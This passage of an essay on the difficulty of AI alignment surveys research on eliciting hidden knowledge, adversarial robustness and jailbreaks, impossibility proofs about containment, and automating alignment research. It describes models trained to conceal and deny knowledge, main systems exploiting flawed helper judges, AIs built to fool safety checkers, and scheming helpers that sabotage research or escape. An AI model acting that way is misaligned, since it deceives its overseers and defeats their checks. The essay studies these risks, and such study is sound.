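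Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. They tested several of these methods on school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Methods meant to find the truth were picking up the character's opinion, which resembles the human simulator on a small scale. By comparison, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Given statements by politicians and others, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

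They also tested whether the methods could spot malicious computer commands after training on almost entirely harmless ones, as someone looking for rare misbehaviour would have to. Nearly every method scored 0.75 or less. A probe fitted to simple statements comparing the sizes of numbers got 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with claims about political values, the methods were about as confident on the politics as on the maths. Combining methods helped a little but not reliably. These failures undermine the claim that ELK is already easy, but they don't show that it is hard for every method, because the tests covered only known methods on fairly small models.

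Other experiments use models that withhold knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. In all three cases, the most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of the model's reply, such as "The user I am talking to is", and letting the model continue.

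The secrets in that study were artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead uses models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misreport certain subjects. Asking a model whether its own answer was truthful detected lies well, and probes were an effective alternative that took little compute. General training in honesty improved lie detection slightly in one model and not in another. *MechELK* (2026) reports a method that finds the parts of a network that seem to hold knowledge, checks that they affect the answer, and then adjusts the network's activity to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The significance of that figure depends on how often the method also finds "knowledge" that a model doesn't have.

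These studies test whether a model will reveal something it can already express. That matters a lot in practice, because a model that hides what it knows is dangerous even when the secret is ordinary. But somebody has to know the secret to score the experiment, and the answer has to be in human terms. The studies therefore don't test for ontology mismatch, in which the model's knowledge may not translate readily into human terms.

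Two recent proposals use the model to report on its own internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternative personality inside a model to reveal what the main one leaves out, on the theory that a model has better access to its own states than an outside program would. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good its evaluator is, across a wide range of quality, and then tells it in deployment that the evaluator is ideal, in the hope that it will answer as though nobody could be fooled. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so the model has to extrapolate. It might take an ideal evaluator to be one who knows everything the model knows, or only a more careful version of the human evaluators from training. These two interpretations would lead to different answers only on questions where those evaluators could not have found the truth.

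Canavan and colleagues warn that such differences may go unnoticed because the methods are most useful where nobody has right answers to compare them with, for example in looking for AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't spot. In those cases, a method may stop tracking the truth without anyone noticing until something goes badly wrong.

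## Worst case or typical case: adversarial inputs and impossibility proofs

In the ELK game, a breaker can defeat a method by describing one case in which it fails, however unlikely. Two other kinds of argument about alignment also rely on unlikely cases. One starts from inputs that hostile people devise to make AI systems misbehave, and the other from theorems about what no algorithm can do. Both can give good reasons to believe in worst-case hardness, meaning that no method handles every instance. What they imply about real AI systems depends on how often the worst instances come up, which depends on whether anyone is looking for them.

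### Cats, guacamole and hostile users

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. In about 2013, researchers found that they could make classifiers mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gives the example of a good classifier that labels a photograph "tabby cat" with 88% confidence and the altered copy "guacamole" with 99%.

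Carlini has written many papers showing that proposed defences against adversarial examples don't work. In a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told alignment researchers that they had a similar problem. Language models look aligned in ordinary use, but developers want them to behave well even when someone is trying hard to make them misbehave. Carlini's field had produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. On a standard set of small images, the best defences seemed to be improving steadily in 2020, but they hardly advanced over the next four years. He urged his audience not to choose a problem that was a "strict superset of the adversarial example problem", because if they did, they would lose.

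His warning contains a reduction. Suppose somebody has a method that makes any AI model behave as its developers intend on every input, including inputs designed by an attacker. If she applied it to an image classifier meant to label each picture as a person would, she would have a classifier that no altered picture could fool. The reduction is almost immediate, because labelling pictures is one of the tasks the method covers.

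The reduction holds only for this demanding kind of alignment, which covers every model and every input. A method for aligning text-only chatbots might do nothing for image classifiers. The reduction also doesn't apply to intent alignment in Christiano's sense, because an AI that mistakes a cat for guacamole may still be trying its best to label the picture.

When users are hostile, it also matters whose intentions the AI is supposed to follow. If a criminal is the operator, an AI that helps him commit a crime is aligned with him. The argument makes sense when the operator is a company that wants its chatbot to refuse certain requests, and a user tricks the chatbot into agreeing. The chatbot may have misunderstood the situation, which would be a mistake, or it may have stopped trying to do what the company wants, which would be a failure of intent alignment. Counting successful tricks doesn't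 show which of these happened.

### How much 9,000 papers prove

The reduction gives a high lower bound only if no method makes robust classification easy. Carlini's evidence for this is better than most records of failure because researchers can automatically test a defence for an image classifier. He says he can tell within two days whether one works, so the defences he reports as failures probably did fail.

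But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put part of the blame on how people did the research. They say researchers chased good scores without rigorous, standardised evaluation, and proposed makeshift defences that seemed to work until somebody tested them properly. If so, the 9,000 papers contain far fewer than 9,000 serious attempts. Carlini also suggests that the field may have picked too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. He remarks that any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole. At least one kind of system, a child's brain, can therefore do the task, so the failures are evidence about the ways people have trained neural networks so far.

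After the talk, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave asked whether text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because an image gives an attacker about a million numbers to adjust, while a text has perhaps a thousand words, each from a limited vocabulary. He worried more about how to check whether a defence works. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but nobody has a formula that identifies every response containing instructions for a bomb. Researchers could therefore solve the problem for language models without knowing it, or wrongly believe they had solved it.

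Companies that run chatbots can also make the worst case harder to reach without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hostile attempt in 100 succeeds. A user who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. If the company closes his account after five suspicious attempts, his chance falls to about 5%. If 1,000 hostile users try, about 49 will still succeed. A company might accept that if the result is a rude poem, but not if it is help with a biological weapon. So the difficulty of worst-case robustness matters for alignment to the extent that a single failure would be a disaster.

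### When an AI does the searching

Carlini argues that attacks are worth studying even where there are no attackers, because if someone who is trying to make a model fail can't do it, the model won't fail by chance either. This is right, but a model that never fails by chance may still fail when someone attacks it.

The most important adversary may be another AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, examines plans in which a helper model helps align a more powerful main system, for example by scoring its answers in training. The main system may then have the ability and incentive to find answers that the helper wrongly scores highly. FAR AI's researchers subjectively rated popular alignment plans and judged this risk to be high in many of them and present in all. They worried less about outsiders tricking an aligned main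 system, especially if it could improve itself and fix its own weaknesses, though they acknowledged that even superintelligent systems might never become robust.

Helpers matter so much because a large search can turn their rare mistakes into the usual result. If a helper wrongly approves only one bad plan in 100,000 and the main system considers ten bad plans, the chance that the helper approves any of them is about one in 10,000. If the main system considers a million bad plans and proposes the ones the helper likes best, about ten will get through, even though the helper is just as accurate.

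The robustness argument is strongest here, since a plan that relies on a helper to withstand a powerful search does need a robust helper. But the argument applies only to such plans. Developers can limit the search, have people check the plans it selects, or use the helper only to watch for trouble, not to provide training rewards.

### A perfect test for harmful programs

In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. The proof is a short reduction in the strict sense.

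Suppose there is a perfect harm test. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. Do something that harms people.

If T stops, the new program goes on to step 2 and harms people. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches step 2 and harms no one. Running the harm test on the new program would therefore show whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, the harm test would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so a perfect harm test is impossible.

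For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. If step 2 opens the gates of a dam, a perfect harm test could settle the conjecture by reporting whether the program is dangerous.

This proof avoids most of the faults of informal arguments. It shows that a harm test could be used to solve the halting problem, which is the right direction for showing that the test is hard to build. The translation is trivial, and no method, known or unknown, can solve the halting problem. But the proof rules out only a test that is right about every program, while alignment requires building one good AI, or a few.

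Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. They inferred that predicting such a machine is as hard as predicting programs in general. They accepted that approximate tests are still possible, with an error rate that can be as small as we like but never zero.

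### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Some press coverage presented the proof as showing that safe advanced AI is impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputes this. It mainly argues that although no procedure can predict the behavior of all programs, people routinely predict particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict, and engineers have formally proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

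CSER also rejects the assumption about simulation. Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and eraser can carry out any algorithm, yet people don't choose what to calculate at random. Developers could likewise build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs as part of its work. The assumption also combines two abilities that a designer might keep separate, simulating a program and doing something terrible if the simulation ends a certain way. The proof can treat step 1 as safe because simulation alone harms nobody. CSER did not conclude that AI would be predictable in practice, since complex programs often have unintended effects.

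Yampolskiy, who is much more pessimistic, agrees about the scope of the proof. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says that Alfonseca and colleagues, whose work had circulated before publication, proved only that containment is unsolvable for arbitrary programs. He still thinks powerful AI can't be contained, but for other reasons.

A test also doesn't have to be perfect to be safe. A perfect test never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. Without the second requirement, the first is easy to meet, because a test that rejects everything never approves a harmful program. A more useful test would approve a program only if it found a proof of safety within an hour. It would reject the Goldbach program, along with many harmless ones. All of its errors would be rejections of harmless programs, so the unavoidable error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues describe doesn't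 have to include approvals of harmful ones.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) describes the limit more exactly in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, where he claims to prove that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably at once (roughly, without approving an unsafe system, missing a safe one, or taking unreasonably long). He applies this both to unlimited inputs and to the class of all finite machines. The second case answers the objection that the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to real computers because their memory is finite. But developers don't need to recognise every safe system, only one that passes and is good enough to use. None of these theorems settles whether every system that passes will be too weak to compete with systems that fail.

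*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, using the same theorems to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Yet an ordinary laptop is expressive in the relevant sense, and its owner can predict most of what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that people sensibly open phone apps every day, though nobody has a general proof that doing so won't set off a chain of events that launches missiles. They doubt that we could be equally relaxed about a superintelligence. This doubt seems reasonable, but it comes from what such a machine might do, not from the halting problem.

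### One hundred and eighty-one million machines

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". Turing machines are very simple computers, some of which eventually stop while others run for ever. The busy beaver problem is to find the most steps that a machine with n internal states, starting with a blank memory, can take before stopping. No algorithm can solve this for every n. When they wrote, people knew the exact answers only for machines with fewer than five states. The longest-running five-state machine then known to stop took 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others hadn't stopped but might.

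*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case. It decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops and proves that the maximum running time is 47,176,870 steps, using a program to check the whole proof. So a problem that is undecidable in general can still have a proved answer for each of these machines.

The example also supports the pessimists to some extent, because it was the first new busy beaver value in more than 40 years, and it was for machines far simpler than any AI. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a record-holding six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and infer that an enormous machine must be harder still to predict. But size is a poor guide to predictability, because the busy beaver contest searches all machines of a given size for the most extreme one, whereas engineers write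 large programs to do a job and can write them so that others can check them.

### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues turn this reply into a proposal in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), which they say mostly restates established theorems for AI. They first show why no program can correctly check every AI. Given any such checker, an adversary could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way.

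They argue that developers should build AIs from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve safety, instead of trying to check arbitrary AIs. Above all, they want a guarantee that every AI will stop. An ordinary neural network always stops, because a single run does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output, so a computer can determine whether it is aligned.

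Checking every 30-bit input takes about a billion runs, which is feasible. A one-kilobyte prompt has 8,192 bits, so checking every possible prompt would take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ runs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable problem can still be intractable. They suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a "judge" program examines each output as the AI produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. The user then sees only outputs that the judge accepts, regardless of how the AI works internally.

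This guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. Melo and colleagues assume that a program that correctly decides whether an output is acceptable already exists, and they say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. The assumption skips much of what people find hard about alignment. For example, a judge that can't tell whether the diamond is still in the vault will approve the plan with the screen.

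Agents bring back the halting problem in a milder form. Each call to the language model stops, but the loop of calls may not. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps, or a rule that penalizes the AI more for each further step until stopping is always its best choice. The counter works whatever goal the AI pursues, but the rule works only if the AI actually pursues the goal that includes the penalty, so it relies on the kind of alignment it is meant to help guarantee. Neither prevents an agent from doing harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues accept that halting doesn't make an AI aligned, and claim only that it makes alignment possible to check.

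### How long it takes to agree

Other recent proofs concern time. Nayebi's February 2025 preprint, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation between a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob. A task can be in any of D states. Alice and Rob each start with their own probabilities for these states, and an objective gives each state a value between 0 and 1. They exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of the objective's expected value differ by at most ε. Nayebi assumes that both are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and know which states the other can initially tell apart.

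Nayebi proves that a number of messages proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²) is always enough, where D is the number of possible states. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D is about a million if 20 yes-or-no facts describe the state, and about a trillion if 40 do. Nayebi contrasts this with an earlier result of Aaronson's, in which Alice and Rob start with the same probabilities and need a number of messages proportional to only 1/(δε²), or 1,000 here, however many states there are. The D term comes from letting them start with different probabilities.

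This formula gives an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a much faster way to agree. Nayebi's lower bound means that no protocol can avoid the slowdown that results when the numbers of tasks and agents grow exponentially. Nayebi also finds exponential slowdowns if Alice and Rob have limited computing power and their messages are noisy.

Nayebi presents the model as a best case, so anything slow in it should be slower in practice. It is a best case in that Alice and Rob are ideally rational, but their task is demanding because it requires them to agree about each objective to a set precision. People's wishes for different tasks are related, so an AI that learns that a landlord won't tolerate threats has learned something about thousands of situations, and it can ask when it is unsure. To apply the lower bound to intent alignment, someone would have to show that real wishes are so unrelated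 that an AI must learn them one at a time. Nayebi does say that alignment becomes more feasible when people can avoid the explosion in the number of task states.

### How rare safe systems are

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes broader claims about how hard it is to check an AI. The central one is that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete once the AI is expressive enough. A problem is in coNP if a wrong "yes" always has a disproof that is quick to check. For example, "this AI never misbehaves" can be disproved with one input on which it misbehaves. A fast method for any coNP-complete problem would imply that P = NP. The paper is a single-author preprint from June 2025, and Yao said then that a computer-checked version of its main proofs was still in progress.

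Yao says that this remains true if we tolerate a small error rate, such as one in a million. But people can estimate an error rate by checking a random sample, as Armstrong and his colleagues proposed for question-answering AIs. Three million correct answers in a row would give about 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. This isn't a proof, and it could mislead us badly if the AI behaves differently during tests or if a hostile user picks the inputs. For ordinary use, though, it is the kind of evidence people rely on for medicines and aircraft parts, and a theorem about worst-case verification doesn't weaken it.

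Another of Yao's theorems is that safe behaviours make up at most a fraction 2^(−2ᵐ) of all possible behaviours, where m measures how expressive the AI is. Suppose an AI can face 1,024 situations, each described by ten yes-or-no facts, and has two options in each, only one of which is safe. Only one of its 2¹⁰²⁴ possible behaviours is then always safe. This rarity would make safe systems hard to find if developers chose behaviours at random, but a rare behaviour can be easy to program. For example, only one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no rules correctly reports whether a ten-digit binary number is even, and a beginner can write it in a minute.

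Yao also argues that as AI becomes more capable, an accident could do more damage, so society will tolerate a smaller chance of one, and the tolerable error rate will approach zero. This argument requires potential damage to grow without limit. If the tolerable chance levelled off at one in a billion a year, the standard would be severe but not perfect. Yao concludes that we must limit AI's capabilities, accept risk that we can't eliminate, or find approaches to safety that don't rely on verification. We have already accepted such risk in nearly everything that engineers have ever built. The important question is how large the risk is, which the theorems don't address.

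### A proof about learning to be human-like

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating AI with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A valid proof would also matter for alignment, because many people hope that AI will learn from examples to judge as people do. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails because it treats one kind of data as if it were another.

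Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can sample as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. Her task is to find a reasonably short program that predicts the behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argued that a method for doing this could be used to solve a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. That problem is to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than a coin toss.

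The direction of this reduction is right. But the hard problem concerns data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while the engineer's data comes from people. Her method might work well on human behaviour and fail on, for example, data scrambled with a cryptographic function. Using it on the hard problem requires assuming that it works on every kind of data, which is a much greater ability than learning to imitate people. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues never characterised human behaviour mathematically. They required only that a computer could sample it efficiently, which is also true of the scrambled data.

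Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nothing else in the proof changes, and it would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, though programs have been able to do that since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof leaves out whatever makes photographs learnable, and it could also leave out something that makes human behaviour learnable.

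Guerzhoy also considers ways to repair the proof. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pencil and paper, so perhaps human behaviour includes some unlearnable data. But examples that include the written working may be easy to learn from, and if someone removes the working, that may be the only reason the problem is hard. A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of learning programs, some of which suit the data very well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning can produce human-like AI, only that nobody has proved it can't.

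Any of the worst-case theorems would need the same repair to apply to actual AI systems. Someone would have to describe the systems developers are likely to build precisely enough to reason about them, then show that typical ones are hard to align. However, a capable AI that wanted to deceive its developers would look for the cases their checks can't handle, as the AI in Melo and colleagues' proof does. Worst-case results therefore matter more if AIs are already misaligned and know how people will check them.

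### Similar problems without a reduction

Studying one problem can provide evidence about another even when neither reduces to the other. Doctors learn about human diseases from mice because some of the same processes cause disease in both, even though curing a mouse doesn't by itself provide a cure for people. Some alignment researchers propose to study present-day AI in the same way, by looking for problems that arise naturally in current systems and seem to come from the same process as a feared future problem.

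An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, sometimes absurdly. A classifier that makes such mistakes but labels ordinary photographs correctly has learned something different from what its developers meant to teach, and the difference shows only on unusual inputs. An AI could acquire the wrong goals in a similar way, by learning goals that match its developers' wishes in training but depart from them later. If so, robustness and alignment might be hard for the same reason, even for kinds of alignment that Carlini's reduction doesn't cover.

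How much this should change someone's mind depends on how differently she would expect the proxy problem to go if alignment were easy rather than hard. Someone might give alignment a 40% chance of being easy, and think that robustness had a 90% chance of resisting ten years of work if alignment is hard and a 60% chance if it is easy. Learning that it did resist lowers her probability that alignment is easy to 0.24/0.78, or about 31%. If researchers had solved robustness, that probability would have risen to 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. If she had thought the two problems were unrelated, she would have given robustness the same chance of resisting in both cases, and neither result would have changed her estimate.

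A proxy is informative mainly when it shares a cause with the problem we care about. One explanation for adversarial examples is that classifiers learn from still photographs, while people see objects move and turn. If this is the main cause, a cat photo misclassified as guacamole has little to do with how an AI acquires goals. Jailbreaks of language models may be a better proxy, because developers train these models to be helpful and harmless, and that training fails to carry over to unusual requests.

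The proxy also has a different standard for success. A company can protect a chatbot by adding a second program that blocks dangerous requests. This may be an excellent defence, but it is weak evidence about alignment because it doesn't change what the chatbot has learned. A training method that made classifiers label even the strangest pictures as people do would be much better evidence, because it would close the gap between what developers intend and what the system learns.

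Researchers can study a similar proxy for ELK in current models, which is whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it. Training a model to give the same answer in every conversation would not be enough, because a reporter can also be consistent by always saying what people would believe.

A valid reduction stays valid however powerful AI becomes, but a proxy relies on two problems having the same cause, and that may stop being true. Later systems may learn in new ways or recognise when people are testing them, so a solution that works today could fail on them. A problem that persists as models grow is somewhat easier to project forward, since something new would have to make it disappear in more capable systems.

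## Who does the solving: using AI to do alignment research

Most estimates of alignment's difficulty assume that people will do the work. AI companies increasingly hope that AI systems will do much of it, and if those systems can, estimates based on human effort may be far too high. The usual objection is that an AI able to solve alignment for us would have to be aligned already, so handing over the work is as hard as doing it ourselves.

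### The plan and the objection

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He thought people had to align one modest system well enough to use it, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. They could check the system's work because he expected judging research to be easier than producing it.

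The following year, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, mainly by building an automated researcher of roughly human ability. It disbanded the team in 2024, but the idea of automating alignment research spread. In a 2025 post, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that models able to automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away, and that they would do the first alignment projects that people depended on.

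Yudkowsky had already argued against such plans in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He thinks that any system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to help much, because it can't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one a few months later. A system strong enough to do that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, so people would have to align it before using it. He also thinks that checking its plans first wouldn't make it safe. The plans would be valuable because they relied on facts that people don't know, so people couldn't foresee all the consequences. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to alignment research. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would be too clever and dangerous to trust, and that a human-level one couldn't solve it.

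This argument is meant to apply even to a low standard of success. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, the difficulty is that people have to find those methods quickly and can't recover from a fatal mistake. Leike's plan amounts to asking an AI to find the methods.

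### When the circle closes

Let H be an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and let S be an aligned superintelligence. As before, c(X) is the least cost of achieving X, measured here in years of human research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that H is no harder to build than S, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research too, and weaker systems might also be good enough. One way to get S is to build H and have it do most of the rest. If t is the human work still needed after H exists, then

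c(H) ≤ c(S) ≤ c(H) + t.

If t is small, H and S take almost the same amount of work. In that sense delegating alignment is as hard as doing it ourselves, but this doesn't tell us whether the amount of work is large or small. Suppose that people working alone would need 8,100 researcher-years to align a superintelligence. A pessimist who concludes that H must also take almost 8,100 makes the equivocation about methods, because 8,100 is the figure for only one method. If H takes 100 and t is 20, then S takes at most 120. Carlsmith says that he used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for people working alone, and now thinks this was the wrong question.

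The pessimist's circularity objection requires that aligning the helper take about as much work as aligning the superintelligence. That would be so if nearly all of the difficulty lay in getting a safe expert-level researcher, but Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring its own problems. A helper might also do its research as many short tasks, none of which requires long-term goals or much knowledge of its own situation. Yudkowsky would reply that the abilities needed for original research are the dangerous ones. That is possible, but it is a claim about AI systems and doesn't follow from the need for a trustworthy helper.

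There could also be several helpers, each aligning a more capable successor. The table gives invented figures for five generations, the last of which is the superintelligence. The figures are in researcher-years, or the equivalent AI work.

| Generation | Work needed to align it | Research it then does | Usable research if people can rely on 80% | Usable research if people can rely on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
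| 1 | 100 | 400 | 320 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,200 | 960 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 3,600 | 2,880 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 10,800 | 8,640 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 8,100 | | | |

If people can rely on 80% of the research, each generation of AI supplies more alignment research than the next one needs. The first supplies 320 researcher-years and the second needs 300, the second supplies 960 and the third needs 900, and so on. People do only the first 100 researcher-years, although the superintelligence needs 8,100. Using AI to do alignment research is not circular here, because the first helper needs far less alignment work than the last system.

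If people can rely on only half of the research that each generation does, they have to make up the difference. The first generation supplies 200 of the 300 researcher-years that the second needs, which leaves a gap of 100. The gaps at the next three steps are 300, 900 and 2,700, so people do 4,100 researcher-years in all, including the 100 for the first generation. This is about half of 8,100, so delegation still helps a great deal, but a team that can manage only 150 will never get past the first generation. With these figures, people have no further work to do after the first 100 if they can rely on at least 75% of the research. Delegation saves nothing only if no system that needs much less than 8,100 researcher-years can do any useful part of the work.

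The table leaves out the danger of trusting a bad result. If each of the four hand-offs has a 10% chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The growth from row to row is also uncertain. Yudkowsky expects many new problems to appear together when AI becomes much more capable. The last row might then be 80,000, and people could not have predicted that from the earlier rows.

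### Where delegation could fail

Carlsmith thinks that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert-level alignment research, so for a time somebody will probably have an AI that can help with it. He mainly asks why people might fail to get good work out of that AI or to use the work well.

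Some of the reasons are mundane. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback. Companies may not do the tedious engineering needed to make an AI good at a particular job. Even if they have an AI that can help, they may give it too little computing power, or too little time before somebody builds a more dangerous one. Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to these problems beyond doing the work and slowing AI development to allow time for it. Alignment might also be too hard to solve with any amount of research at the level of the best human experts.

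People may also be unable to evaluate what the helper produces. It may tell researchers what they already believe, cheat in a way that earns a good score, or produce work that they don't know what to make of. A helper could do any of this without scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

A scheming helper would be worse, because it might sabotage its research, hold back good ideas or use its position to escape. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do this research may well not be schemers, particularly if developers build them much like current models, which he thinks are very unlikely to be scheming. If they are schemers, people might detect the scheming and train it away. Failing that, people could accept only work they can check very thoroughly. He finds this option frightening and would want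 it to be temporary.

Carlsmith also answers a narrower version of the circularity objection. Some alignment research is experimental, and some is what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. The objection is that people need to do a great deal of conceptual research before they can build an AI that does it for them. Carlsmith replies that people don't have to make much progress in physics to build an AI that does physics, and he takes the same view of ethics. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to test ways of checking conceptual research. For example, developers could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists who can't judge string theory themselves can recover those results with the AI's help.

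This is a sensible order of work, and it shows that the plan needn't be circular, though not that it will succeed. Each test requires a question whose answer somebody already knows, but people would rely on the method for questions whose answers nobody knows. They could test it on harder and harder questions with known answers, but a scheming AI could behave well on exactly those.

### Checking and finding

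Leike's hope that people can check research they couldn't have produced resembles the belief that P and NP differ. Anyone can confirm the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them would have taken centuries. Carlsmith also uses this example, because the check works even if a lying superintelligence supplied the factors.

Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check valuable output from a more capable mind is therefore too strong in general. No person could check the proof of the fifth busy beaver value by hand, but a simple program could. The program can do this because mathematicians have agreed on exactly what a proof is, whereas nobody has a definition of "this training method will produce a safe superintelligence" that a program could apply.

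Most checking also relies on knowing something about the source. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. If she reviews 100 proposals by careful colleagues and half are sound, she approves on average 45 sound ones and 5 unsound ones, so 90% of what she approves is sound. If she reviews 100 proposals by an AI that writes persuasively and only 5 are sound, she approves on average 4.5 sound ones and 9.5 unsound ones, so only about a third of what she approves is sound, although she is just as good at reviewing as before. If the AI learns which mistakes she misses, that share will fall further.

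Human researchers also disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years failing to settle whether he or Christiano was right, although both were honest humans. Yudkowsky asked how the same people would judge work by "aliens who are possibly lying". The disagreement is good evidence that checking arguments about alignment is hard. It is weaker evidence that checking experimental results is hard, because the two men could agree on the results while disagreeing about what they meant. Anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment without AI must also believe that people can recognise a solution when they produce one. If they delegated the work to AI, they would lose the confidence that whoever produced the solution was trying to get it right.

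### Debate as a reduction

One proposal is to have AIs help with the checking. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge, each rewarded for winning. In one example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. She learns what she needs without looking anything up, because each AI has a reason to mention whatever hurts the other's case.

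Their theoretical result is a reduction from judging a hard question to judging one short exchange. Suppose the judge can use only efficient (polynomial-time) methods. If a single AI gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can settle any question in NP by checking the evidence. If two AIs debate and both play ideally, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more.

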